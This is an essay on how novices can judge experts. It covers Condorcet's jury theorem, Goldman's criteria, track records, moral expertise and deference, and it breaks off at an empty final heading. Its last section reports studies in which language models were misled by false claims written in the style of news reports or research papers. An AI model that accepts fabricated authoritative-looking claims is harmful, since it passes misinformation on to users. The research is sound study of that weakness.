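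If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same formula gives 101 voters a 2.1% chance of a correct majority, which is much worse than any one voter's chance of being right. Popular misconceptions have the same effect. Most people who have a view on cracking knuckles have the wrong one, so polling more of them makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

Copied web text violates the assumption that sources are independent. If 101 pages copy one source that is right 60% of the time, they are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right 60% of the time, no more often than a single page.

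Even if voters don't copy one another, they may not be independent in the way Condorcet needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to think that people must be independent if they don't influence one another. A hundred doctors who have never met may have learned from the same textbook, and if it is wrong, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

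Shared evidence limits how much a larger group can improve accuracy. Suppose the evidence points to the right answer in 90% of cases, and each voter is then right 60% of the time. In the other 10%, the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right 40% of the time. A single voter is right in 58% of all cases, and a majority of 101 voters is right in about 88%. No group, however large, can do better than 90%, because a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong answer when the evidence is misleading. Likewise, another thousand pages based on the same clinical trial can't correct a fault in the trial.

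### Appraisals and credentials

The patient could ask other surgeons what they think of these two surgeons, rather than asking them about his back. Goldman treats degrees, licences and professional posts as already available evidence of what other experts think of someone. An examiner who passes a student confirms that the student has mastered the methods and basic facts the profession accepts.

A credential is therefore another form of agreement, and is only as reliable as the profession that grants it. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had impressive credentials but very doubtful expertise. People can also keep their credentials after their judgement declines. Grundmann gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS.

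Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, proposed ranking people with a doctorate above those with only a first degree, and active researchers above those with only a doctorate. She argued that anyone could apply this ranking with a Google search. Credentials may therefore be the easiest of the five kinds of evidence for an AI system to obtain. It could look up both surgeons in a medical register and count how often other researchers cite them.

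The ranking is good at eliminating people with no qualifications. It helps less in lasting disputes, where both sides usually have distinguished supporters. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who became an ally of the "merchants of doubt", campaigners who contested established science on subjects such as tobacco and climate. Such campaigns also set up institutions and prizes that look much like the established ones to an outsider. Citation counts can mislead too, because researchers often cite a paper for being controversial or a convenient survey. They may also ignore dissenters, either because the dissenters' work is poor or because the field is unwilling to consider it, and the count will be low in both cases.

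A novice who turns to people who specialise in judging experts still has to decide which of them to trust. If the two surgeons' supporters disagree about that too, he has the same problem as before.

### Interests and biases

If the first surgeon owns a share in the clinic that would perform the operation, and the second gains nothing either way, the patient has some reason to prefer the second. Goldman supports this with a 1999 paper in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues compared published studies of new cancer drugs. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, but in only 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap doesn't show that anyone lied, because companies may have commissioned studies mainly of drugs that already looked promising, or left disappointing results unpublished.

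A novice who knows nothing about surgery can often see what a surgeon stands to gain. But as Grundmann notes, interests can only count against a source, since plenty of people with nothing to gain are also ignorant. And often both sides have something to gain. The second surgeon may run exercise classes. Climate sceptics funded by industry accuse climate scientists of protecting their grants, and Levy accepts that scientists do want money and prestige. A common reply is that anyone who overturned the consensus would become famous. Levy doubts that this settles the question for a novice, because overturning the consensus would take years of work and the cooperation of many laboratories, and both are hard to get for an unpopular idea. He thinks the two sides aren't equally compromised, but that it takes expertise to see why.

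An AI system can read the funding statement in a medical paper, but most web pages have no such statement, and people can hide their influence. The tobacco industry paid for real research into rarer causes of lung cancer, so its funding didn't look corrupting. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating results to attract money. No individual in the field would think to declare such a bias, so looking for declarations wouldn't reveal it.

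### Track records

Goldman thinks past success may be a novice's best evidence, but it is puzzling how a novice could check it. To know how often the surgeons have been right, the patient needs to know the right answers, which a novice doesn't know.

His solution is that a statement can be esoteric at one time and not at another. His example is that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Today only someone with astronomical knowledge can say whether that is true, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If the same person makes many such forecasts and they keep coming true, a novice can conclude that she has some special knowledge or method, without learning what it is.

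A non-expert can judge some experts by their results. A driver who has no idea why his car won't start can see that it starts after the mechanic has worked on it. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success when there are many possible answers and most are wrong. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a series of steps that worked among countless others that would have failed.

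Track records can also support the other kinds of evidence. Once a novice has verified a few experts through their track records, he has some reason to trust the people they train or recommend, and then to give weight to what most of those people believe. Goldman admits that a novice often can't get these records, for example when he is a juror listening to two expert witnesses.

The patient can ask how many of each surgeon's patients were free of pain after a year, but the surgeon with the better figures may have taken the easier cases. Levy gives a similar example about car maintenance. If your new brake pads work, you know your mechanic can fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. To find out, you would have to randomly assign many drivers to different mechanics.

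Experts sometimes can't agree on an outcome even after it has happened. Levy cites one estimate that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another that it led to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries. Other researchers have found that deaths from all causes tend to fall in a recession. If experts disagree about deaths, which are among the easiest outcomes to count, a novice has little hope of scoring economists' predictions about subtler harms.

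Grundmann restricts track records to predictive sciences such as astrophysics and experimental chemistry, and excludes biology, history, politics, mathematics and philosophy. This seems too strict, since biologists predict how a crop will respond to a disease, and a computer can check a formal proof for someone who can't follow a line of it. His exclusion of history and philosophy is more plausible. Similarly, nobody will ever be able to observe what the woman in the earlier example owed her brother.

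Where outcomes are clear, an AI system is better placed than a juror to judge a source, because it can find thousands of old forecasts, compare them with later events, and score them with a program. But it has to watch for selective records, since forecasters advertise their successes and can delete their failures.

### Choosing an adviser without feedback

In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung studied how people choose advisers when they can and can't check the answers. They ran nine online experiments, with 360 participants in the final data, in which people either judged which of two boxes contained more dots or dated historical events. Each participant gave an answer, saw a computer-generated adviser's answer, and then gave a final one. After practising with two advisers, participants could choose which one to consult.

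In one experiment, being able to check advisers' answers greatly changed whom people consulted. Participants estimated dates and could consult an accurate adviser, whose answers clustered around the true date, or an agreeable one, whose answers clustered around the date the participant had just given. Participants who had learned the correct answers during practice chose the agreeable adviser only 17% of the time, compared with 51% for those who had not.

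Without feedback, people also preferred an adviser who often agreed with them to one who agreed less often, choosing the first in 61% of trials with dots and 63% of trials with dates. With feedback, people chose the first in 52% of trials with dates, which is about chance, but the difference between the two experiments with dates was not statistically significant.

Preferring advisers who agree is somewhat reasonable, because agreement is a weak sign of accuracy when the adviser is independent and the person choosing does better than chance. Participants were right about the dots 71% of the time. An independent adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree with them in 0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.2 = 62.6% of trials, which includes trials where both are right and trials where both are wrong. An independent adviser who is right 60% of the time will agree in 54.2%.

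In another experiment with dots, one adviser agreed with the participant 80% of the time, whether the participant was right or wrong. This adviser was what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, and its agreement was no evidence that the participant was right. Participants without feedback chose it 46% of the time over an adviser who was right 80% of the time, so on average they did not distinguish between the two. A language model that preferred sources that matched its existing beliefs would run the same risk, particularly if it had learned those beliefs from the same pages in pretraining.

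### How accurate records can mislead

Philosophers have tended to assume that track records would work well if novices could obtain and assess them. In *Track Records*, Huang tested this with a computer simulation in which everyone's record was public and correctly scored. Simulated scientists tossed a coin once in each round and tried to work out how often it lands heads, choosing among six possibilities. They differed in how well they learned from the tosses and how much they relied on colleagues. They consulted the colleagues whose past predictions of the tosses had scored best.

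For comparison, Huang ran a version in which the scientists tracked one another's scores but never changed their beliefs in response. On average over 600 runs, the scientists who listened to the top performers ended up less accurate than those who worked alone. Among those who listened, the most respected scientists were also much less likely to be the most accurate.

This happened because track records are short at the beginning, so some scientists have good ones through luck, and others move towards those scientists' views. By the time the records are long enough to be informative, everyone believes nearly the same thing, and even a long series of coin tosses can hardly distinguish someone who expects heads 70% of the time from someone who expects it 72% of the time.

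When the scientists ignored one another until the 51st round, their accuracy improved greatly once they began to listen. Having half of them choose colleagues to consult at random, which kept opinions more varied, helped less. Huang doubts that either remedy is easy to adopt, because waiting requires many past predictions and there may be few, and because no individual scientist has a reason to consult poor performers for the good of the group.

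Other models have produced better results. In one by Bruner and Holman, agents slowly learn whom to consult, and the unreliable ones end up listening to the reliable ones. Huang attributes the difference partly to the slower learning and partly to those agents seeing only the results of the colleagues they consulted. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has recommended that novices imitate whoever has performed best so far, but he wants them to match the best available expert, whereas Huang asks whether a community of experts can recognise its own best members. Huang's simulation is therefore a weak argument against checking an astronomer's forecasts, but it does count against relying on a field's opinion of its own experts and against reading much into a short run of successes. If writers on the web copy whoever was right early on, their later records will look alike, and an AI system will struggle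 to tell which writers were knowledgeable.

### Should we abandon the problem?

Levy's doubts about each kind of evidence add up to a general argument. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert judges questions in a field outside their own, as when a physicist settles a question about vaccines by reading the studies alone. Trespassers are often wrong because they don't know which findings the field has good reason to discount. A novice who tries to decide whether a consensus is independent enough, or whether a source of money distorts research, is also judging questions in someone else's field. Levy argues that if experts can't reliably judge questions outside their own field, a novice certainly can't.

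Levy accepts that people use Goldman's criteria, and that doing so is often sensible, but he points out that people on both sides of a dispute use them. Someone who trusts a contrarian institute checks its fellows' credentials and trusts the fellows, just as someone who trusts a famous university does with its professors. The criteria extend trust from old sources to new ones, so they help only people who already trust the right sources. Levy concludes that philosophers should stop trying to solve the problem this way.

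The eclipse is hard to fit into this account, because people can see the sky go dark without trusting an institution. Levy grants that some records are this clear, but replies that disputes about such matters don't last, so where the criterion works we have usually used it already. That is a fair point about famous controversies, which survive because they are hard to check, but many choices between sources never become controversies. Someone choosing between two weather services can learn a lot from last month's forecasts, even if nobody has ever argued about which is better.

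Laypeople can't use agreement among experts until they can identify the experts, so Grundmann proposes that they start instead with how science selects its members. Most people know that science requires training, encourages competition and rewards criticism, so they can treat scientists as at least minimally expert and then follow the consensus among them. They should stop if they learn that the selection has broken down, as it did in Soviet biology under Trofim Lysenko. This is good advice for someone with no strong view about science, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the competition is rigged, because that person will also distrust reports that it is fair. It also doesn't help where there is no science to consult, as with many of the questions people send to advice columnists.

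Levy has since become somewhat more tolerant of trespassing. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that outsiders with relevant skills and evidence can defend their judgements more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that such outsiders also need a refined sense of how and to whom to defer. An AI system with broad medical knowledge might quite easily have the skills and evidence but still lack that sense.

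If Levy is right about how trust spreads, a system's initial trust matters more than any checklist it applies later. It acquires that trust from its training text and its developers' choices. An instruction to check credentials would only lead it to favour graduates of the institutions it already favoured.

Levy would rather improve the signals of reliability than people's ability to read them. As towns grew and buyers no longer knew the sellers, societies developed food laws, trade associations and stock exchanges, which made it safer to deal with strangers. He would like similar arrangements for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people and genuine experts are easier to notice than charlatans. He also warns that such arrangements could give governments or companies too much power. A single reader can do very little to bring them about, but an AI developer can do more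 because it decides which pages its system retrieves and what the system learns about where they came from.

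## Are there moral experts, and could anyone recognise them?

A moral expert is someone whose moral judgements are more often right, or better justified, than most people's. Socrates seems to have thought such a person could exist, and philosophers still argue about it. The woman whose brother gambles has a more immediate problem, because even if one of her friends is a moral expert, she has to work out which one.

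### The credentials problem

People who lack moral expertise need advice, but they don't know enough to tell whether the advice they get about a complicated situation is correct. Those who could tell already have the expertise, so they don't need to ask anyone else for it. The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls this the credentials problem. He concludes that the people moral experts could help have no way to identify them, but not that there are no moral experts.

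The first step has an exception. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, cites the adage that a lawyer who represents himself has a fool for a client. Likewise, an expert on family duties might distrust her judgement about her own brother and ask a colleague. Cholbi counts her as a non-expert on that occasion, but unlike most non-experts, she could have learned how good her colleague is from cases that didn't involve her.

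Drivers can't follow a mechanic's reasoning either, but they can see whether the car starts. The credentials problem is therefore special to ethics only if non-experts have no similar way to check a moral expert's advice by its results.

Cholbi considers requiring that moral experts also be motivated by their own advice, since someone who gave perfect moral advice without caring about morality would be a strange moral expert. He thinks this requirement wouldn't help a novice recognise experts, and he seems to be right, because plenty of people sincerely live by mistaken principles.

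A novice in ethics knows more about the subject than a novice in surgery knows about surgery. Cholbi points out that nearly everyone knows there is something wrong with lying, hurting people and breaking promises. So the woman can rule out a friend who suggests cheating her brother out of his savings, but few advisers would suggest that. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, saw very little merit in stating true general precepts, because a word like "charity" already implies approval. Friends who all favour kindness and honesty can still disagree about the loan.

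### Why the usual evidence falls short

The philosopher Martin Hoffmann applied the criteria that people use to identify scientific experts to morality, and found that none of them worked. This seemed implausible to him at first, because moral experts sit on ethics committees and play an important part in public debate. He concluded that there is no real conflict, since these people can perform useful tasks even if nobody can identify them as experts on what is right.

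Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, explain that track records, qualifications, reputation and consensus are less useful for identifying moral experts than other experts, because they all depend on some agreement about how to measure reliability. Surgeons who disagree about an operation agree that the patient should end up with less pain, but people who disagree about ethics often disagree about what to aim for. Bina and colleagues note that people have at various times treated gurus, elders, priests, philosophers and shamans as moral experts.

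However, some of Goldman's five kinds of evidence fail more badly than others. Credentials are weak evidence, because examiners could award a doctorate in ethics to two people who reach opposite conclusions about abortion. Evidence about interests still has some use. If the brother owes money to the friend who recommends the loan, the woman has a reason to discount that friend's advice, whatever she believes about ethics.

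A novice can also assess arguments more easily in ethics than in surgery, where most premises are ones only specialists can check. If a friend warns the woman that the loan would teach her brother to expect a rescue every time, she can judge for herself how much that matters. But then she is relying on her own moral judgement, and the friend has helped her think without her having to trust him as an expert.

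Developers who wanted an AI system to copy moral experts would face the same difficulty. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) argues that other tasks have a benchmark, or "ground truth", for checking answers, but people with different moral views don't agree on one for ethics.

### Judging advice by its results

One proposed solution is to look at what happens to people who take a supposed expert's advice. Suppose several people in a close-knit village follow an older neighbour's advice about quarrels, marriages and debts, and their lives improve while nothing else important changes. The other villagers can infer that her advice was correct. If this happens often enough, the best explanation may be that she has moral knowledge. The villagers need some moral sense to recognise an improvement, but much less than they would need to work out the advice themselves, just as a diner can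 tell that a soup is good without being able to cook it.

This would let people check moral advice by its results, as they check a repair by whether the car starts. But the check already assumes a view of what is good. If the woman refuses the loan on the neighbour's advice, and her brother gives up gambling but breaks with her, some villagers will call the result a success and others a failure. They would probably have disagreed about the loan for the same reason, so none of them can tell from the outcome which adviser to trust.

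The check also assumes that acting rightly tends to make a person's own life go better. Ancient Greek moralists tried to show that it does, but some cases seem to count against it. A man finds a later will in which his father left the house to his sister, and a friend advises him to burn it. He does, and he pays off his debts, sleeps soundly and is never found out. A nurse follows good advice to report a dangerous surgeon and loses her job. If we judged advisers only by what happened to the people who took their advice, we would rank the man's adviser above the nurse's.

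We could count the effects on everyone, including the sister and the surgeon's future patients. That would give the right result in both cases. But we would then have to decide how much one person's loss should count against another's gain, which is the kind of moral question we wanted an expert to answer.

The villagers also face the problem Levy raised about brake pads, because people who ask for advice in a crisis might well have recovered without it.

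The check works best for outcomes that nearly everyone agrees are better, such as getting out of debt or no longer being afraid at home. Much everyday advice aims at such outcomes, so the check could expose a bad adviser and give some support to a good one. It is much less useful when people disagree about what they should want or what they owe one another.

### Describing a good judge before hearing the verdict

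Another approach is to describe good judges by qualities other than their conclusions. If we can recognise them by these qualities, we don't need to know the right answers first.

Hume tried to identify expert judges of art. He thought that beauty exists only in the perceiver's mind, but he thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal. His standard of taste is the joint verdict of "true judges", who have good sense, notice fine details, have practice in the art, have compared many works, and are free from prejudice. He thought such people were rare.

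Hume illustrates the ability to notice fine details with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, but one mentions a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. He adds that the two men's palates would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the barrel, but it would have been harder to convince the people who laughed.

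Moral questions rarely have a physical test that shows whose judgement was right, so much depends on whether people can recognise true judges by other means. Hume admits that this question is embarrassing. He answers that whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can dispute with evidence as they do other facts. He also relies on time. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but readers in Paris and London still admired Homer two thousand years after the Athenians did.

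Hume qualifies this standard when he turns to morals. He thinks a reader can easily excuse an old poet's mistaken science, but that someone confident of his own moral standard will rightly refuse to set it aside for any writer. He therefore treats the brutality of Homer's heroes as a defect in the poems, and condemns the morality of the Quran because it doesn't fit what he calls "civilized society". A Muslim reader could fairly ask whether Hume was free from prejudice when he wrote that, and Hume's list of qualities gives the two of them no agreed way to settle the question.

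In 1951 the American philosopher John Rawls made a similar attempt for ethics. His competent moral judges are reasonably intelligent, though they needn't be brilliant, and they know what an ordinary educated person knows about the world. They follow the evidence, look for reasons on both sides, are willing to change their minds, and try to allow for their own prejudices. They also have a sympathetic understanding of the interests that conflict in moral cases. They don't have to hold a particular moral view. Rawls warned against defining competence by race, class or membership of an institution, because these have no known connection with finding out what is right.

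Rawls then restricted which of their judgements count. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the verdict, must have looked into the facts of a real conflict and must feel certain of the answer. The judge also must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying a moral theory, because Rawls wanted to use these judgements to test theories. He wanted to find principles that would account for what competent judges agree on, and was not choosing people for others to obey.

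Bina and colleagues describe how Owen Schaefer and Julian Savulescu have updated this idea with a list of six abilities. A reliable moral judge reasons logically, understands moral concepts, knows the relevant facts, is open to revising opinions, understands other people's points of view, and avoids bias. These abilities are easier to test for than moral truth, and Bina and colleagues think the list could help people identify reliable judges and train better ones.

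But the last ability isn't morally neutral. Schaefer and Savulescu define bias as letting irrelevant factors affect a judgement, and one of their examples is favouring relatives in public life. It makes sense for a minister awarding contracts to ignore family ties. For the woman, though, the fact that the borrower is her brother might be a source of bias or the most important reason to help him, and deciding which requires a moral judgement. Two people could also have all six abilities and still disagree because they started from different values.

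Hume allowed for some disagreement among good judges. He thought a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that nobody could prove these preferences wrong. If some moral differences are like this, a cautious adviser and a generous one might give the woman different answers without either being unwise, and an AI system looking for a single wisest source wouldn't find one. But Hume didn't think every difference was innocent, and his list doesn't show which ones are.

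### Are moral philosophers better judges?

Moral philosophers may seem the obvious candidates, since they study moral questions for a living. *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers* (Lohmar, 2021) supports their claim to expertise by comparing a person with her future self. Suppose the woman spends a month thinking about the loan. She finds out what usually happens in such cases, considers similar ones, asks herself whether resentment is influencing her, and talks to people she respects. Most of us would trust her answer at the end of the month more than her first reaction. Moral philosophers spend far longer on moral questions, read the work of others who have studied them, and present their views to colleagues who look for mistakes. If a month made the woman more reliable, years of this work should have made philosophers even more so.

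The month would probably help the woman partly because she would learn more about her brother. Lohmar therefore imagines someone who already knows all the relevant facts, and still expects more thought, reading and criticism to help her. He claims that philosophers do significantly better than the average person, not that they are as reliable as doctors or engineers.

Disagreement among philosophers limits how reliable they can be as a group, and we can calculate the limit without knowing the right answers. If a yes-or-no question has one correct answer and philosophers divide evenly on it, half of them are wrong, so their average reliability on that question is 50%. If they divide 70 to 30, their average reliability is either 70% or 30%. This is compatible with Lohmar's claim, because the public might do worse. But when philosophers are evenly divided, a novice who picks one at random has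 only a 50% chance of getting the right answer.

Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects several common arguments against moral expertise, including the argument from disagreement and the argument that nobody can identify the experts, but he still denies that philosophers have it. According to Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, one of Archard's reasons is that moral philosophy draws heavily on common-sense morality, which makes it doubtful that philosophers can reach moral judgements that other people can't.

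In *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2022) surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training and experience help people acquire it. Bina and colleagues report that almost 50% of those surveyed thought philosophers were better both at analysing moral matters and at knowing what is right, while almost 40% thought they were better only at analysis. In *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise*, Niv argues that the two abilities are linked, because someone who understands a moral problem better should, other things being equal, also judge it better.

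That is plausible, but the survey is weak evidence for it, because it records philosophers' opinion of their own profession, and they benefit if other people agree. Philosophers who advise others may be more modest. Those interviewed for *Philosophers in research ethics committees* did not regard themselves as ethics experts, although their committees had recruited them for their background in ethics.

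### Testing philosophers' judgements

Researchers can check whether philosophers' moral answers depend on things that shouldn't matter, even though they can't mark the answers right or wrong. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of a set of moral dilemmas influenced philosophers' answers about as much as other people's.

They then looked for conditions under which expertise would help. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* describes an experiment with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was to flip a switch, sending it down a side track where it would kill one person. The other was to put one person in its path, by pushing him or dropping him through a trapdoor.

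People who read the switch case first gave it an average of 3.2 on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Those who had already read about pushing or dropping someone gave it 4.2. The order also affected whether people rated the two cases as equally bad. Of the philosophers who specialised in ethics, 26% did so when the switch case came first and 56% when it came second. For other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The effect looks larger for ethicists, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

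Another question concerned a disease that would kill 800 people. Participants could choose a programme that would certainly save 200, or one that had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise would save nobody. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options were described by how many would die, but only 32% did when they were described by how many would be saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

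Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order and wording of the cases influenced them just as much. Philosophers who reported expertise on these problems, or a stable opinion about them, were influenced no less. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found this surprising and said they were still inclined to think that enough expertise would help.

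The evidence about general principles is less consistent. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. In the 2012 experiment, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading the cases in one order and 46% after reading them in the other. In the later experiment, the figures were 59% and 62%, which is no real difference.

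Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one case, a man on a pier could make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark would then kill a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned the five being saved or the fisherman being killed, while the philosophers' answers showed no significant effect. By a strict statistical standard, only a framing like that of the disease question influenced the philosophers. This suggests that philosophers have a small advantage. However, the difference between the groups across all five cases was not statistically significant, and the result for laypeople in the shark case would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests.

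If a question has one right answer, a judge who gives different answers to it must be wrong at least once. These experiments are therefore evidence that philosophers' quick verdicts on short, artificial cases are unreliable. They are weaker evidence against Lohmar's view, because a 15-second pause is not much like years of reading and criticism. Consistency wouldn't prove expertise either, since a fanatic may give the same answer every time.

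### Testing ethicists' conduct

The woman might instead look for someone who lives well. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, collected 18 measures of how ethicists behave compared with other professors. Ethicists voted as often as the rest, about 1.1 times a year. They replied to 62% of emails that appeared to come from students, compared with 59% for other philosophers and 58% for professors in other fields. At conferences, 17% of people in ethics sessions left their cups behind, compared with 18% in other sessions. Of the books off the shelf in academic libraries, 8.5% of the ethics books were missing, compared with 5.7% of the other philosophy books, though students may have taken some of them.

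Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 of the measures, giving each equal weight. Ethicists broke the norm being measured 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Schwitzgebel and Rust acknowledge that the measures leave out a great deal. The measures don't cover whether ethicists speak more gently to their children, for example.

Schwitzgebel and Rust's *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* reports a survey in which ethicists held stricter views on eating meat than other professors did. Sixty percent of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other departments. But 37% of ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of professors in other departments.

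None of this shows that ethicists' views are mistaken, since a doctor who smokes can still be right about smoking. Schaefer and Savulescu, who have some confidence in philosophers' moral judgements, say they don't think philosophers are better people. But the evidence does make it harder to identify good judges by their conduct. If ethicists are better judges than other people, their behaviour doesn't show it, and if the woman chooses an adviser who lives well, she may be choosing someone with self-control rather than insight.

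### Why deferring about morality seems odd

Suppose the woman did find a moral expert. Many philosophers think it would still be odd for her to adopt a moral view just because the expert held it. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, McGrath (2011) treats this oddness as a problem for moral realists, who believe there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. Cory Davia and Michele Palmira illustrate the puzzle with two cases in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*. Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia because a geography expert told him so, which seems fine. John believes that eating meat is permissible only because Stephanie, whom he considers a moral expert, told him so, which seems suspicious.

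McGrath's puzzle has three steps. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not be suspicious. But it does seem suspicious, so moral realism appears to be false. McGrath herself doesn't draw that conclusion, and thinks one of the realist's possible replies is promising. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan observes that even people who defend moral deference usually accept that they need to explain why it seems suspicious.

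The puzzle applies only to what McGrath calls pure moral deference. If John wants to give to whichever charity saves the most lives and asks Stephanie which one that is, he is relying on her knowledge of charities. If he asks her to grade an essay by a student who has annoyed him all term, he is relying on her lack of bias. Neither seems odd, but it would seem odd if John slapped a colleague and explained only that Stephanie had told him it was permissible in this situation.

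Controversy doesn't fully explain why deferring to others on moral questions seems suspicious. It may explain part of it, since deferring about whether capital punishment deters crime, a controversial factual question, also seems suspicious. But Davia and Palmira point out that it would be strange to defer about whether torturing babies is wrong, even though nobody disputes the answer.

Their own explanation is that John and Stephanie are epistemic peers, meaning each is as well placed as the other to find the answer. Once we exclude cases in which Stephanie knows more facts or is thinking more clearly, nothing obvious makes her better placed than John. Deferring to an equal is odd on any subject. If two people have the same map and equally good eyesight, it would be strange for one to accept the other's reading without looking. On this view, such deference can be odd even if there are moral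 facts.

This fits ordinary conversations between friends very well. It is less convincing when applied to someone who has thought about a moral question for years, who is not a peer if Lohmar is right. The credentials problem may explain some of the remaining oddness. Luc can look at a map or take a bus to Tartu, but John can't do anything similar to confirm that Stephanie is an expert.

Alison Hills, another philosopher, argues that someone who defers to an expert gets a verdict without the understanding behind it. This objection would apply even if everyone could recognise the expert. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and work out what to do in similar cases. Suppose the woman accepts on trust that she shouldn't lend the money. A week later her brother asks her to pay his landlord directly, and the verdict about the loan doesn't help her. If she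 had understood that the danger was putting cash in his hands, she could have answered the new question herself. Hills also thinks that people deserve full moral credit only when they act for the reasons that make the act right, which someone who merely follows instructions doesn't do.

David Enoch defends deference by pointing to the people a mistake could hurt. If the woman knows that a friend is more likely than she is to be right, she takes a greater risk of wronging her brother or her children by relying on herself. It would be self-indulgent to impose that risk on them for the satisfaction of working it out alone. Enoch seems right about urgent decisions, but his argument assumes that she knows who is more reliable, and the credentials problem is about how she could know that.

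An adviser can avoid much of the difficulty by giving reasons, because a novice can often check whether a conclusion follows from its premises even when nobody can show her that the premises are true. Mintz-Woo distinguishes strong moral experts, who reliably know which moral position is correct, from weak ones, who know several plausible positions and can work out what follows from each. He thinks philosophers are well placed to be weak experts. A weak expert might point out that if the woman refuses the loan because nobody should ever shield an adult from his own mistakes, she should also refuse to pay for his treatment. She can follow that inference herself and decide whether to keep the principle.

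### What "wisest" means depends on what morality is

For a moral realist, the wisest source on a moral question is the one whose moral beliefs are most often true, so reliability means the same in ethics as in medicine, but it is difficult to measure. Cholbi argues that moral expertise requires knowledge of the correct moral theory. On this view, if utilitarianism is correct, and we should do whatever produces the most wellbeing overall, a moral expert must be a utilitarian and advise accordingly. A novice might then have to know which theory is correct before she could tell whom to trust. Cholbi may be asking too much of experts, since people can speak a language perfectly without being able to state its grammar. But an adviser who is always right and can't say why would be even harder to recognise.

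Relativists believe that moral truth depends on the commitments of a person or a community, so they have no reason to expect one source to be wisest for everyone. If moral truth depends on the person, the woman's best adviser is whoever best understands what her commitments imply, and that adviser may be useless to a neighbour who cares less about family. She can at least tell whether the adviser understands what matters to her. If it depends on the community, she may have to defer to someone who knows its values better than she does.

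Rejecting realism doesn't always lead to relativism. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that moral requirements follow from commitments anyone must have in order to act at all. On her view, moral questions have the same answers for everybody, even though those answers don't exist independently of us. Davia and Palmira point out that McGrath's puzzle applies to her view just as it does to realism, and so does the problem of finding out who is right.

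Expressivists believe that moral claims express attitudes such as approval and do not describe facts. For them, calling a source the wisest is partly endorsing how it forms its attitudes. The choice needn't be arbitrary, because an expressivist can prefer sources that are well informed, consistent and sympathetic, much as Hume preferred experienced critics while believing that beauty exists only in the mind. But that preference is itself a moral attitude. An expressivist could accept a developer's ranking of medical websites by how often their predictions came true as a factual finding, but would regard the developer's ranking of moral advisers by wisdom as partly a statement of the developer's own values, however much data went into it.

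## Do language models give more weight to reliable sources?

Goldman's formula suggests that an AI system should change its answer a lot when a claim comes from a source that is usually right, a little when it comes from an unreliable source, and not at all when it merely copies another source. Researchers can test a language model against this standard by attributing the same claim to different sources and measuring how much the model's answer changes. Most have used factual questions whose answers they could look up or had invented themselves.

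Early chatbots were strongly influenced by how authoritative a source looked. In *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*, Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and two open models, Vicuna and Alpaca, false statements such as "water itself is highly toxic", written as tweets, blog posts, news reports or research papers. ChatGPT's accuracy on direct questions about the statements fell from over 95% to 32.9%. All three models made more mistakes as the style became more authoritative. A research paper is usually better evidence than a tweet, so the habit is reasonable, but anyone can imitate a paper's style.

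### Invented facts from invented sources

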